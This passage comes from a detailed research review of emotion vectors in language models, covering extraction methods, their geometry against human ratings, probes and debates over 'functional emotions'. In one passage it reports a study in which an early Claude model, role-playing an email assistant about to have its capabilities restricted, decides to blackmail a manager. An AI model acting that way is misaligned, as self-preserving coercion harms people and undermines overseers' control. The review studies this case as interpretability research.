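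A sparse autoencoder is a second neural network that learns to reconstruct each activation as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a large dictionary. Training it requires no emotion labels, so it can reveal distinctions nobody thought to list. But the researcher has to work out what each feature represents, and one emotion may be spread over several features. Shu and colleagues (2026), whom Hollowell lists among concurrent work, use sparse autoencoders to study emotion inference. Jeong mistakenly describes the 171 Claude vectors as sparse-autoencoder features, but they are differences of means.

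### Jeong's comparison of extraction methods

Jeong's main question was whether a model gives better emotion directions when it writes emotional text or when it reads it. In the generation method, a model wrote ten stories for each of 20 emotions, and Jeong took the activation at the midpoint of each story. In the comprehension method, the model read three prewritten passages per emotion, and Jeong took the activation at the last token. In both methods, Jeong used activations from the middle layer and subtracted the average activation for neutral text.

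Jeong steered nine small models, from GPT-2 to Llama 3.2, but compared extraction methods on a different set of seven model versions. Only the two versions of Llama 3.2 are in both groups. The table gives the average cosine similarity between emotion vectors, and Jeong treats lower values as better.

| Model | Version | Generation | Comprehension |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2 1.7B | instruction-tuned | 0.357 | 0.665 |
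| Llama 3.2 3B | instruction-tuned | 0.441 | 0.596 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | base | 0.633 | 0.668 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | instruction-tuned | 0.493 | 0.606 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | base | 0.531 | 0.630 |
| Mistral 7B | instruction-tuned | 0.442 | 0.601 |
| Mistral 7B | base | 0.439 | 0.597 |

Generation gave more distinct vectors in all seven cases. The cause is unclear, because the two methods also differ in the number of texts and the position of the token. The neutral average matters too, because it is part of each of the 20 vectors. Any peculiarity of the neutral passages therefore makes the vectors more alike, and the comprehension method used only three such passages.

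A low average cosine is also a weak sign of quality, since random vectors with thousands of entries would have cosines near zero. Jeong reports a p-value of 0.007 for the difference, but it comes from one model and from averages that overlap heavily because each leaves out only one text.

Jeong also found that the cosine between the "happy" and "sad" vectors was not negative in any model, and concluded that the method used on Claude fails to organize emotions by pleasantness in small models. But the method used on Claude subtracts the average over emotions, whereas Jeong subtracted a neutral average. Subtracting the average over emotions makes the emotion vectors add up to zero, so at least some of their cosines must be negative. The positive cosines may therefore be due as much to Jeong's choice of baseline as to the size of the models.

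### How much the results depend on implementation

In a second paper, *Shared Emotion Geometry Across Small Language Models* (2026), Jeong did subtract the average over emotions, and applied a single comprehension procedure to base and instruction-tuned versions of six models. For each version, Jeong computed the cosine between every pair of 21 emotion vectors, then compared the rankings of these 210 cosines between versions. Among five of the instruction-tuned models, the rank correlations ranged from 0.74 to 0.92. The layer where the vectors were most distinct ranged from 25% to 58% of the way through the model, so two-thirds depth isn't a general rule.

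The same data can help in choosing between a base and an instruction-tuned model. A base model can't reliably follow an instruction to write a sad story, but it can process an existing one, and its vectors can't be a product of assistant training. An instruction-tuned model is closer to what people use. For the five models, the two versions agreed at 0.92 to 0.99, so the choice hardly affected how the emotions relate to one another. The directions themselves may still have differed, since rotating all the vectors together would leave the cosines between them unchanged. The exception was Gemma 3 1B, at 0.19. Nearly all activations of its base version pointed the same way, and its deeper layers were numerically unstable, so its cosines are unreliable.

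Agreement was much lower when Jeong changed the procedure within a single model.

| What changed | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehension or generation | 0.091 | 0.355 |
| Eight settings within generation | 0.019 | 0.033 |
| 16-bit or 8-bit numbers within generation | 0.215 | 0.527 |

In the middle row, both sets of vectors in each comparison came from Jeong's own pipelines, and their agreement was about 0.02 or 0.03. Hollowell cites these figures from Jeong's paper as showing that implementation choices can reduce agreement between studies to that level, but they support a narrower claim because they don't compare separate studies. The eight settings, which include the number of prompts and samples, the token position, the layer and the baseline, also changed together, so nobody can tell which of them mattered.

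One of the two pipelines also appears to have used only one prompt and one randomly sampled text per emotion. A vector from one text reflects everything about that text, so a second run with identical settings might have disagreed with the first almost as much as the other pipeline did. The paper also describes this condition inconsistently. The main text equates it with the 8-bit run in the bottom row, but then the middle and bottom rows would match, and they don't. A figure caption describes it as a 16-bit run.

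The result is a good reason to report every setting and use many texts, but it is not evidence that carefully built vectors are arbitrary. Hollowell's own replication suggests they are not. It used the published settings and 1,200 stories per emotion, and much of the structure found in Claude also appeared in a model from another developer.

Rounding a model's numbers can change the stories it writes, so the bottom row mixes differences in the texts with differences in how the model represents them. When Hollowell kept the stories fixed and compared 16-bit with 32-bit extraction, the matching vectors had cosines of at least 0.9998. He did not test 8-bit numbers.

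### Faults that come from the texts

If stories about sadness contain the word "sad", the resulting vector may partly represent that word. Hollowell, working alone, checked 300 of his stories and found none that used the word for its emotion or an obvious variant. Because he checked only 300, the true rate could still be as high as about 1%, or about 2,000 stories in the full set. The intended emotion was clearly present in 298 of the 300. One of the other two was meant to show someone perplexed but depicted guilt.

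A story that avoids the word for an emotion can still reveal the emotion through its other words. Hollowell built a second set of vectors from the same stories, using Gemma's token embeddings before any layer had run. In this set, the vectors for "afraid" and "scared" had a cosine similarity of 0.96, compared with 0.99 at layer 31. Word choice alone therefore accounts for much of the similarity between related emotions, although arousal was largely missing from the embeddings.

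The vectors may also reflect the style of the model that wrote the stories. Claude wrote the texts for both the original study and the replication, so the success with Gemma doesn't show that the vectors would look the same if people had written the stories. Hollowell points to work by van der Ben and colleagues (2026), in which the strength of the arousal axis changed with the story collection. Sofroniew and colleagues provide some evidence against a purely stylistic explanation. They built another set of vectors from dialogues, and when they applied both sets to the same test passages, the readings shared on average 66% of their variance. However, both sets came from model-written text, so Claude's prose could still be a common factor.

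Topics can also become tied to one emotion. This is most likely when the collection is very small or its topics haven't been balanced across emotions. In an unbalanced collection, most of the grief passages might be about funerals. In a collection with three passages per emotion, each passage, including its topic, contributes a third of that emotion's average. Balancing the topics helps, but it doesn't control what happens in the stories. Frightened characters, for example, tend to have racing hearts whatever the topic.

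Hollowell found signs of this when he searched ordinary documents for the passages where sixteen fear-related vectors read highest. The top twenty passages for each vector gave 320 entries but only 72 distinct peaks, and he describes the group as behaving like a single detector of racing hearts. Cleaning had left other confounds too. Many of the top passages for "desperate" and "surprised" had no relevant emotional content, with peaks on words like "don't" and "couldn't". Both lists included a patent for a combustion engine.

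## Checking the geometry of emotion directions

Researchers can check whether a set of emotion vectors is arranged sensibly. The vector for "afraid" should point in nearly the same direction as the one for "scared", and vectors for pleasant emotions should lie apart from those for unpleasant ones. Sofroniew and colleagues treat this as a sanity check on the 171 vectors they extracted from Claude Sonnet 4.5. Hollowell repeated the check on Gemma 2 27B and then on the bare token embeddings, where much of the arrangement was already present.

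### Comparing the vectors with human ratings

The simplest comparison is the cosine similarity between every pair of emotion vectors, which gives 14,535 values for 171 vectors. In Claude, the vectors for related emotions such as sadness and grief had high cosine similarity, while those for opposites such as joy and sadness had negative similarity. The extraction method guarantees that some pairs will have negative similarity, but not that those pairs will be opposites.

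Sofroniew and colleagues sorted the vectors into ten groups with k-means. One group contained joy and excitement, another contained sadness and grief, and a third contained anger and hostility.

Principal component analysis (PCA) uses no human ratings, so the first axis it finds could turn out to be anything. To interpret it, researchers correlate each emotion's position on the axis with people's ratings of its valence (how pleasant it is) or its arousal (how intense it is). If x is the position and y the rating, and both average zero, the correlation is

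r = (sum of x × y) / √[(sum of x²) × (sum of y²)]

Suppose "happy", "calm", "sad" and "afraid" have positions 4, 1, −2 and −3 and valence ratings 3, 3, −4 and −2. The products of position and rating add up to 29, the squared positions to 30 and the squared ratings to 38, so the correlation is r = 29 / √(30 × 38) ≈ 0.86. It is below 1 partly because "happy" and "calm" have the same rating but different positions.

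The ratings come from a 1977 study by Russell and Mehrabian, in which 300 people rated 151 emotion terms. Only 45 of those terms are among the 171, so Sofroniew and colleagues ran the PCA on all the vectors and computed the correlations on these 45. The first component accounted for 26% of the variance and correlated with valence at 0.81. The second accounted for 15% and correlated with arousal at 0.66. (The axis labels in the same paper give 27% and 14%.)

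Psychologists often place emotions on these two axes, so a plot of the first two components looks familiar. But the two components account for only 41% of the variance. The plot omits the other 59%, which includes most of what distinguishes emotions that are equally pleasant and equally intense.

### The replication on Gemma 2 27B

Hollowell's vectors come from 205,200 new stories and a base model from a different developer. Their first component runs from "optimistic" and "kind" to "terrified" and "hysterical", and accounts for 26.7% of the variance. The second accounts for 13.4% and runs from "playful" and "outraged" to "nostalgic" and "serene". The first component correlates with valence at 0.72, and the second correlates with arousal at 0.67. The cross-correlations are small (−0.13 between the first component and arousal, −0.02 between the second and valence), so the two components separate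 valence from arousal.

These figures are close to Claude's, and 45 emotions are too few to tell whether the differences are real. The 95% confidence intervals are 0.54 to 0.85 for valence and 0.48 to 0.80 for arousal, and each includes Claude's value.

The clusters are less stable. K-means starts from random points, and different starts can give different groups. The adjusted Rand index measures how well two groupings agree, with 1 for identical groupings and about 0 for chance agreement. Across 50 starts, Gemma's groupings scored 0.69 against one another on average and 0.47 in the worst case. They scored 0.66 on average against Claude's published grouping, so they differ from it only slightly more than they differ from one another.

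Some groups are tightly clustered, such as hostile anger, where 95% of the emotions' ten nearest neighbors belong to the same group. "Infatuated" doesn't fit clearly into any group, since its only strong tie is to "aroused". Hollowell also lists a four-member fatigue group among the loosest, at 28%, but this score could not exceed 30% because each member has only three others in its group to count among its ten nearest neighbors.

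### Why arousal did not count as replicated

Hollowell required an axis to hold across different sets of emotions and different depths in the model. Valence met this condition but arousal did not, so he does not count arousal as replicated, even though its figure of 0.67 is slightly higher than the one for Claude.

Arousal's position among the components depends on which emotions the analysis includes. Gemma's second and third components account for similar shares of the variance, 13.4% and 11.6%, so a different set of emotions can easily reverse their order. When Hollowell refitted the PCA on random sets of 27 emotions, arousal was no longer on the second component in about two-thirds of them, and its median correlation with that component fell to 0.43. He uses this to explain an apparent conflict with *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs* (2026), which used 27 emotions and found no single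 component for arousal in three other models.

The correlation also changes with depth. PCA leaves the sign of each component arbitrary, so Hollowell fixed one sign convention for all layers. The second component's correlation with arousal was −0.28 at layer 10, 0.44 at layer 16 and −0.41 at layer 26, and was reliably positive only from layer 27 on. Choosing layer 31, two-thirds of the way through the model, therefore made the correlation with arousal look more stable across layers than it is.

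The claim that arousal is the second axis fails to replicate, but this doesn't mean that information about arousal is missing. Hollowell (2026), in *The Geometry of Emotion Representations Across Scale, Depth, and Instruction Tuning*, extended the analysis to six Gemma 2 models, a base and an instruction-tuned version at each of three sizes. When he fitted the PCA on only the 45 rated emotions, arousal moved to the third component in all six models, with correlations between 0.67 and 0.77.

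In the same study, results could change a lot from one layer to the next. In the smallest base model, the correlation between the second component and arousal was 0.50 at layer 17 and 0.66 at layer 18, a difference almost as large as the apparent improvement from the smallest base model to the largest.

### The change at layers 22 to 26

In Gemma 2 27B, the shift in pairwise cosines and logit-lens rankings happens mainly in layers 22–26. The correlation with valence rises over the same layers, averaging 0.48 in layers 12–21, 0.69 in layers 22–26, and 0.74 in layers 27–34.

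The follow-up study gives reasons to doubt that the model assembles its emotion concepts halfway through and can put them into words from then on. Emotion words become readable as the geometry settles only under a lenient definition of "readable", which requires the median emotion word to rank in the top 10,000 of 256,000 tokens. In both versions of the 27B model, the median word reaches the top 1,000 only at layer 29 and the top 100 at layer 34, well after the geometry has settled.

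The smaller Gemma 2 models show no such change at half depth. Their geometry settles about a quarter of the way through, and the median emotion word is in the top 10,000 from the first layer. The difference may come from training rather than size, because Google trained the 27B model from scratch and the smaller ones to imitate a larger model.

### Other models and other stories

van der Ben, Baur and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Models Find Happiness?*, tested two smaller instruction-tuned models, Apertus-8B and Google's Gemma-4-E4B. They had each model write nine stories for each of the 171 emotions, then extracted vectors from both models on both sets of stories. Their human ratings came from the NRC-VAD lexicon, a large collection of word ratings. The table gives the highest correlation at any layer.

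| Model | Author of the stories | First component and valence | Second component and arousal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus-8B | Apertus-8B | 0.72 | 0.17 |
| Apertus-8B | Gemma-4-E4B | 0.76 | 0.45 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | Apertus-8B | 0.79 | 0.21 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | Gemma-4-E4B | 0.83 | 0.41 |

Choosing the best of 31 or 40 layers after seeing the results inflates these figures, whereas Hollowell fixed his layer in advance. Even so, valence appears in all four conditions, with far fewer stories than in the larger studies. Arousal depends heavily on the stories: for both models, the arousal figure was at most 0.21 with the Apertus stories and at least 0.41 with the Gemma stories. Van der Ben and colleagues suspect that Gemma's stories vary more in intensity and in physical signs of emotion, but they did not test this.

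The two models also differ in where valence appears. In Apertus-8B, the correlation stays near zero for the first half of the model and passes 0.60 at layer 21 of 32. In Gemma-4-E4B, it peaks before the halfway point. With the Apertus stories, it is close to zero by layer 18 of 42 and recovers only to about 0.2 in the final layers. A researcher who looked only at two-thirds depth would therefore have found almost no valence axis. The overall arrangement of the vectors changes much less over those layers, so the valence information may still be present but no longer lie along the first component.

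Work on images also suggests that the source material affects the geometry. Xing, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?*, extracted vectors for six emotions from three models that accept both text and images. They used seven sources, including stories, photographs of faces and generated scenes. The pairwise similarities among the vectors agreed much more closely between models using the same source (median 0.95) than between sources in the same model (median 0.66). With one collection of face photographs, disgust was near happiness in all three models.

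### How much is already in the token embeddings

If the geometry depends so much on the texts, some of it may come directly from their words. Hollowell tested this with a second set of vectors, built from token embeddings alone. He averaged, centered and cleaned the embeddings just as he had the activations.

This procedure ignores word order and context. "He lost the match but found his friend" and "He lost his friend but found the match" contain the same words, so their averages would be identical, although only the second is sad. Any structure in the resulting vectors must come from the stories' word choice and the meaning stored in each word's embedding.

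| Gemma 2 27B, base | Token embeddings | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| First component and valence | 0.48 | 0.72 |
| Second component and arousal | 0.18 | 0.67 |
| Variance on the first component | 23.1% | 26.7% |
| Variance on the second component | 14.5% | 13.4% |
| Cosine of "joyful" and "happy" | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| Cosine of "compassionate" and "empathetic" | 0.95 | 0.97 |

The nearest neighbors and the split of variance are similar in the two columns. The emotion families also partly appear in the token embeddings. Their clusters have an agreement score of 0.48 with those at layer 31, about the same as the score between the two least similar runs at layer 31.

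Sofroniew and colleagues wrote that they did not find the geometry particularly surprising, and that a simple embedding model applied to their stories, or even to the emotion words alone, might reveal similar structure. Hollowell's baseline largely supports this for valence and the emotion families. The layers still add to the structure, since the share of variation in the valence ratings that the component accounts for (the squared correlation) rises from 23% in the token embeddings to 52% at layer 31.

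The follow-up study found the same pattern in all six Gemma 2 models. In the token embeddings, the correlation with valence was between 0.48 and 0.51, while the correlation with arousal was between 0.13 and 0.18 and never statistically significant. The contrast also held with two other sets of human ratings. In the four smaller models, however, the correlation with valence appeared only after cleaning. In the uncleaned vectors it was below 0.08, so the largest differences among those vectors had little to do with how pleasant the emotions were.

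The baseline also changes how to interpret a more striking result. Hollowell used four-fifths of the emotions to fit a rotation and a single scaling factor that mapped one model's emotion vectors onto another's, then tested the mapping on the rest. Across fifteen pairs of models, every held-out vector but one landed nearest its counterpart in the other model. This could suggest that the models had independently learned the same representation of emotion.

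But the method also matched every emotion when applied to the token embeddings, before any layer had run. Hollowell also repeated the test with stories on different topics for the two models. Simple word counts, which use no language model, did about as well on this version, matching about 88% of the emotions. The shared geometry may therefore depend heavily on the vocabulary that Claude uses for each emotion.

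### Whether the layers build arousal

Hollowell concludes from the figure of 0.18 that the network has to build its own representation of arousal. The figure is plausibly low because single words indicate pleasantness better than intensity. "Funeral" is unpleasant in most contexts, but "running" may describe a relaxed morning or an escape. *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs* supports this explanation with a test on isolated words from a lexicon of 44,728. The words' positions on the model's valence axis correlated with human ratings at up to 0.71, compared with at most 0.23 on the arousal axis.

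The baseline still does not fully support the conclusion about the network. The baseline compared arousal only with the second component, and even at layer 31 arousal can move to the third when the set of emotions changes. Earlier research that Hollowell cites recovered human emotion ratings from static word vectors, although arousal did not appear among their leading components. At layer 31, a fit that combined several components to match the arousal ratings reached 0.89. Running the same fit on the token embeddings, with some emotions held out, would show more directly how much information about arousal they lack.

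### What a tidy map supports

An emotion map that matches human ratings is good evidence that the extraction worked, meaning that the stories conveyed roughly the intended emotions and the averaging preserved them. If "afraid" landed next to "joyful", the researcher would have reason to look for mislabeled stories or a programming error.

The map is much weaker evidence about what the model computes, because averaging the words of the stories produces a good part of it. Word choice can't explain all of it, though, because Xing and colleagues found that the first component also tended to track valence for pictures of faces, which contain no words. But with six emotions, a few changes in position can shift that correlation a lot.

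In *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models*, Choi and Weber (2026) found a valence–arousal layout using Reddit comments instead of generated stories. They trained a classifier for each pair of emotions and treated its accuracy as a distance, so emotions that were easy to tell apart were placed far from each other. The map matched human ratings better than chance at 36 of 42 layers in Gemma-2-9B and 17 of 32 in Mistral-7B.

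This makes it less likely that the layout is specific to Claude's prose. But Choi and Weber asked the models to name the emotion in each comment, and they built the map only from the comments the models labeled correctly, which were less than a fifth of the total. The activations may therefore partly reflect the label the model was about to give. The variance was also spread over many dimensions, so a two-dimensional map again left out most of the differences between emotions.

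None of these maps shows that a model uses the vectors, or that a vector gives an accurate reading on a new passage. In Hollowell's data, each vector is an average over 1,200 stories, and averaging hides errors that vary from one text to the next. The vectors for "afraid" and "scared" are so close together that their readings hardly distinguish the two.

### Where the vectors peak in ordinary text

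Researchers often check what a vector responds to by searching a large collection of documents for the places where its reading is highest. Sofroniew and colleagues did this for Claude and found that the top passages illustrated the intended emotions. Hollowell searched 47,274 documents, about 25 million tokens, in the same way and also recorded the token where each vector's reading peaked.

For 90 of the 171 vectors (52.6%), that token had no conceptual content. It was a numeral for 21% of the vectors, punctuation or another symbol for 14%, whitespace for 12%, and a function word for 6%. The share of misleading peaks is probably higher, because Hollowell did not judge whether the other 81 tokens were related to emotion. "Pounding", for instance, could describe a heartbeat but also the use of a hammer.

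As a baseline, Hollowell put 200 random directions through the same procedure. They peaked on tokens without conceptual content 66% of the time, compared with 51.5% for the emotion vectors. So these peaks come largely from searching millions of tokens for an extreme value, which tends to turn up odd tokens for any direction. The emotion vectors' advantage is less certain than it would be with 171 independent cases, because related vectors often share a peak. For example, eight of the ten vectors in the joy family peaked on the same digit in the same document.

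The digits mostly come from chat logs in which placeholders such as "NAME_1" replaced people's names. In "NAME_1 was overjoyed", the vector's reading may be highest on the "1", before the model has processed "overjoyed", so the reading must depend on earlier text or on the model's prediction of what follows. Hollowell leaves open whether such peaks are artifacts of the placeholders. Earlier research found that models gather information about sentiment at names and punctuation marks, so a peak there could be meaningful.

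An emotion vector's reading rarely peaks on the word for that emotion, even in documents that contain the word. Among the twenty highest-reading documents for each vector, a total of 148 across all vectors contained the emotion's word, and the reading peaked on that word in only nine of them. The surrounding passages usually fit the emotion, with exceptions such as those for "desperate" and "surprised". A high reading is therefore better evidence about a passage than about the token where it peaks, and a researcher who reports only the top token may misidentify what caused the reading.

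Hollowell also used the highest-reading documents to argue that the geometry holds in ordinary text. For every pair of vectors, he correlated their readings across 831,703 tokens, and the results matched the pairwise cosines at 0.91. Much of this agreement arises because both readings are dot products with the same activations. If activations varied equally in every direction, the correlation between two readings would equal the cosine of the two vectors, even if neither vector were related to emotion. Repeating the test with random directions that have the same pairwise cosines would show how much of the 0.91 is specific to emotion.

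## Working out whose emotion a reading reflects, and when

A high reading along the "afraid" vector does not show whose fear it reflects. The user or a character in a story may be frightened, or the model may be about to write a worried reply. The reading could also come from a single word such as "terror".

The same emotion vector can reflect different characters' emotions at different points in a text. Sofroniew and colleagues gave an early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 the role of Alex, an email assistant at a fictional company where a manager was about to restrict its capabilities. The reading on the "desperate" vector rose when the model read an email in which the manager begged a colleague to keep his affair secret. It rose again when the model, writing as Alex, noted that it had seven minutes left and decided to blackmail the manager.

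### Changing one detail at a time

To separate these possibilities, Sofroniew and colleagues compared prompts that differ in one detail and took readings at each token and layer. An important position is the colon after "Assistant", the last token before the reply. The Assistant is the character the model writes as when it answers a user.

In one pair of prompts, a cheerful user has taken Tylenol, has no pain left and asks for help getting more. The dose is either 1,000 mg, which is safe, or 8,000 mg, which is life-threatening. In another pair, a user who has been married for ten years writes that things have been really "good" or "hard" lately. Both versions then continue with the same sentences about an anniversary party.

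A third test compared users who said they were feeling an emotion with users who said they were not. The last test used 16 short texts that each describe two people with different emotions and then mention both people again.

| What the test examined | Early layers | Late layers |
|---|---|---|
| Tylenol dose | No consistent difference at the digit that changes | "Terrified" reads higher for 8,000 mg, most of all at the colon before the reply |
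| "Good" or "hard" before identical sentences | Large difference at that word, very little afterward | The difference continues into the identical sentences, and "happy" reads much higher for "good" at the colon |
| Feeling or not feeling an emotion | Similar readings at the emotion word | The reading stays high for "feeling" and falls to near zero for "not feeling" |
| Second mention of a person | Low reading for that person's emotion | That person's emotion rises, while the other person's stays low |

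The split between early layers, which respond to single words, and later layers, which use context, varies by token. By the end of the sentence containing the negation, even early layers give different readings for the two versions.

The Tylenol result is the clearest case of a reading that matches nobody's stated feelings. The user says they feel great at both doses, yet the "terrified" reading on the user's own words rises. Only a digit changed, so emotional vocabulary can't explain the difference. Sofroniew and colleagues interpret the reading as the model's assessment of the situation.

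The test with two people is the most direct evidence of whose emotion the vectors represent. A word like "her" has no emotional content, so the reading at that word must draw on earlier text. If the vectors measured only the general mood of the passage, the readings for both people's emotions should have risen at "her".

The anniversary result is less clear. The researchers call the late-layer difference in the shared sentences substantial, but in their figure caption they say it peaks at "throwing" and then persists at low levels. Like the Tylenol result, the anniversary result comes from a single pair of prompts.

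Another experiment compared emotion readings at the end of the user's message with readings at the colon before the reply. It used eight prompts in which the user's emotion should differ from the Assistant's, such as a complaint that the last answer was useless. Readings at the two positions correlated at only 0.11, and the "loving" reading rose at the colon in all eight cases. A reading at the colon is therefore weak evidence of the user's emotion, though it helps predict the tone of the reply.

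### Separate directions for the two speakers

In most conversations, the speakers' emotions are related. For instance, an angry user tends to get an apologetic answer. To vary the two emotions independently, Sofroniew and colleagues had a model write dialogues between a person and an AI assistant, with a randomly chosen emotion for each speaker. An excited person might talk to a melancholy assistant.

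They then built four sets of emotion vectors, which differ in whose turns supplied the activations and whose emotion was used to group them.

| Activations from | Grouped by the emotion of | Resulting vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Human turns | Human | Present speaker |
| Assistant turns | Assistant | Present speaker |
| Human turns | Assistant | Other speaker |
| Assistant turns | Human | Other speaker |

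For instance, averaging the model's activations over the Assistant's turns in all dialogues with an angry human, then subtracting the average over all emotions, gives a vector for "the other speaker is angry". The Assistant's own emotion varies at random across these dialogues, so it should largely cancel out.

The two sets of present-speaker vectors were very similar, as were the two sets of other-speaker vectors. But the present-speaker vectors were nearly orthogonal to the other-speaker vectors (their cosines were close to zero), so the model represents "I am angry" and "you are angry" along almost unrelated directions. The emotions were still arranged similarly in both groups, with related emotions close together.

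The 171 vectors built from stories resemble the present-speaker vectors more closely than they do the other-speaker vectors. A low reading along the story-based "angry" vector during the model's reply therefore doesn't show that the model has stopped representing the user's anger. It may represent that anger along a direction the researcher hasn't measured.

Neither group was specific to the Assistant. Replacing "Human" and "Assistant" with generic names gave very similar vectors, as did presenting the dialogue as a story the Assistant was telling. The "present speaker" is whichever character is talking in that turn. Sofroniew and colleagues can't rule out an Assistant-specific representation, partly because they derived their vectors from prewritten texts rather than the model's own replies.

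The other-speaker vectors may also include a reaction to that speaker's emotion. The vector for an angry other speaker was closest to the present-speaker vectors for "sorry" (cosine 0.36) and "guilty" (0.34). Steering with the vector for a frightened other speaker made the model offer reassurance.

But the nearest neighbors of "the other speaker is happy" included "disgusted" and "horrified", which are hard to explain as reactions to happiness. The researchers also warn that the model may have written more convincing dialogues when the two assigned emotions suited each other. If the user is angry, for example, an apologetic assistant may be easier to write than a triumphant one, and this difference would produce the same pattern in the vectors.

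### The search for a lasting state

The emotion vectors represent whatever emotion is relevant to the current or upcoming text, unlike a person's sadness after bad news, which persists while they read a cheerful sentence. When Claude writes a story, for example, the vectors track the character's emotions and may return to the Assistant's at the end, as Sofroniew and colleagues explain in a summary of their work.

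They trained the logistic regression probe for 15 emotions, mentioned earlier, to try to find a separate, lasting record. Each training text began with a scenario describing the speaker's emotion, followed by one of five kinds of speech. The table gives the probe's accuracy on the 10% of texts held back for testing, where random guessing would be right 6.7% of the time.

| What the speaker does after the scenario | Accuracy |
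|---|---|
| Expresses the emotion | 71.3% |
| Hides it behind a different emotion | 76.0% |
| Talks about a neutral topic | 38.6% |
| Tells a story about characters with a different emotion | 76.0% |
| Discusses someone else's emotion | 82.6% |

Sofroniew and colleagues declined to interpret these figures as the discovery of a hidden emotional state, because the probe picked out little emotional text in ordinary documents.

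The probe may have learned to detect a recently stated emotion label, which most ordinary documents don't contain. The prompts used to generate the dialogues required the scenario to state the speaker's emotion explicitly, so attention could copy that information to later tokens.

The wording of the dialogues may also have raised accuracy. In four of the five conditions, a model wrote the speaker's words after being told the emotion, and may have left subtle clues. Accuracy was by far the lowest in the neutral condition, where the dialogues were ready-made and a model wrote only the scenario, as one would expect if such clues mattered.

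The held-out texts shared these features with the training texts, so testing on them could not reveal the problem. A harder test would have been to train the probe on four kinds of dialogue and test it on the fifth, or to remove the explicit statement of the emotion.

This probe's failure does not rule out a lasting emotional state. The researchers suggest that the model might encode one nonlinearly, or in the attention keys and values of earlier tokens. A token's key helps determine how much later tokens draw on it, and its value is the information they take. The model could then retrieve an earlier emotion when it becomes relevant, without representing it at every token in between.

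Such a vector could easily be misnamed. In a related experiment, Sofroniew and colleagues built difference-of-means vectors from dialogues in which a speaker hid one emotion behind another. The vector for hidden anger had its highest readings on statements such as "I am not angry" from people who had reason to be, and steering with the vector for hidden sadness made a grieving character claim to be fine. The researchers therefore call these "emotion deflection" vectors rather than hidden-emotion vectors.

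When users insulted the model, the anger-deflection reading rose on its calm replies, but the ordinary "angry" reading did not. This is consistent with the reply leaving out an emotion that the context suggests, and is not evidence that the Assistant is secretly angry. The researchers could not explain why the deflection vectors also gave high readings on some strongly positive prompts.

### What changes after post-training

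Developers turn a base model into an assistant through post-training. To see how this affects emotion readings, Sofroniew and colleagues compared the base and post-trained versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 at the colon before the reply. Some prompts were neutral, and others were emotionally challenging, such as excessive praise or a question about the model's retirement. The table gives average cosines for a few of the 171 vectors.

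| Emotion vector | Base | Post-trained | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brooding | −0.014 | 0.027 | +0.040 |
| Gloomy | 0.002 | 0.033 | +0.031 |
| Serene | 0.019 | 0.041 | +0.022 |
| Angry | −0.017 | −0.016 | +0.001 |
| Enthusiastic | 0.006 | −0.021 | −0.027 |
| Playful | −0.002 | −0.030 | −0.028 |
| Spiteful | −0.006 | −0.036 | −0.030 |

The researchers describe the effect of post-training as a shift toward less pleasant and less intense emotions, although the readings for "serene", "thankful" and "peaceful" also rose. The pattern of changes was nearly the same for neutral and challenging prompts, with a correlation of 0.90, so the effect seems to be general rather than limited to challenging prompts.

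The readings come from the token just before the reply, so they probably reflect the reply's planned tone. When a user called the model basically perfect, the base version wrote that it was flattered, while the post-trained version wrote that such praise made it a bit uncomfortable. The post-trained version's higher "gloomy" reading is not evidence that training left the model in a gloomy mood.

The comparison assumes that each direction means the same thing before and after post-training, because the researchers took the vectors from the post-trained model and used them on the base model too. If the base model represented playfulness along a direction 60 degrees away from the post-trained "playful" vector, an activation lying entirely along the base model's direction would have a cosine of only 0.5 with that vector, instead of 1.

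Sofroniew and colleagues support the assumption with earlier evidence that representations are stable across post-training, and with the fact that their own results were similar for the two models. The base and post-trained readings correlated across emotions at 0.83 for neutral prompts and 0.67 for challenging ones. This makes a complete change of directions unlikely, but smaller rotations could still matter when the differences are only a few hundredths. Jeong's comparison of base and instruction-tuned models doesn't settle this, because it covered only how the emotions relate to one another. A direct test would be to extract a new set of vectors from the base model and compare them with the originals.

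### The term "functional emotions"

Sofroniew and colleagues use "functional emotions" to mean patterns of expression and behavior that resemble those of a person influenced by an emotion, and that depend on the model's representations of emotion concepts. The evidence for this dependence comes from steering. They do not claim that the model feels anything, that it works like a human brain, or that it has a persistently active emotional state.

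*Do bots feel bad?* (2026) reviews evidence for states in language models that function as positive or negative. It treats "emotion vectors", "emotion concepts" and "functional emotions" as synonyms. Under the original definition, however, "functional emotions" refers to behavior and expression that emotion representations help produce, so a vector that registers a fictional character's grief is not itself a functional emotion.

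Sofroniew and colleagues defend this vocabulary. They argue that calling a model "desperate" describes a measurable pattern with demonstrable effects on behavior, and that researchers who avoid human psychological terms altogether could overlook those effects. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) accepts the evidence about emotion concepts but says this evidence does not concern "complete artificial emotions".

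In *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, the psychologists Goldenberg and Gross (2026) object to the word "functional". In their view, the functions of emotions are to interpret situations in context and to reorganize how a person processes information. Fear, for example, narrows attention and speeds up decisions about threats. Goldenberg and Gross don't require emotions to involve a body or conscious feeling.

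Goldenberg and Gross find partial support for the interpretive function, since Claude's representations respond flexibly to the emotional significance of a conversation. But they think a consistent "fear" vector looks more like the learned meaning of a concept, because brain studies have not found a consistent pattern for each human emotion. This argument relies too much on the vector's consistency. Averaging activations over 1,200 stories gives one vector per emotion however much the individual activations differ, so the vector cannot show that every instance of fear produces similar activations. For the same reason, it is weak evidence for a distinct emotional state.

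Goldenberg and Gross's objection about processing is stronger. They argue that Claude's emotion representations influence the output like any other feature of the context, without narrowing attention or producing a sustained shift in how the model weighs new information. Although the model's structure is fixed while it runs, the earlier tokens it attends to depend on its activations, so an emotion representation could change what it attends to. Sofroniew and colleagues report no measurement of this, so the reorganization that the critics require has been neither shown nor ruled out.

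The two sides also disagree about persistence. Goldenberg and Gross expect an emotion to last through an episode before fading. Sofroniew and colleagues acknowledge that their vectors don't do this, but question whether the requirement suits a transformer, which can retrieve earlier information through attention when needed. More data could show how long an emotion's influence lasts, but wouldn't settle whether repeated retrieval should count as an emotion.

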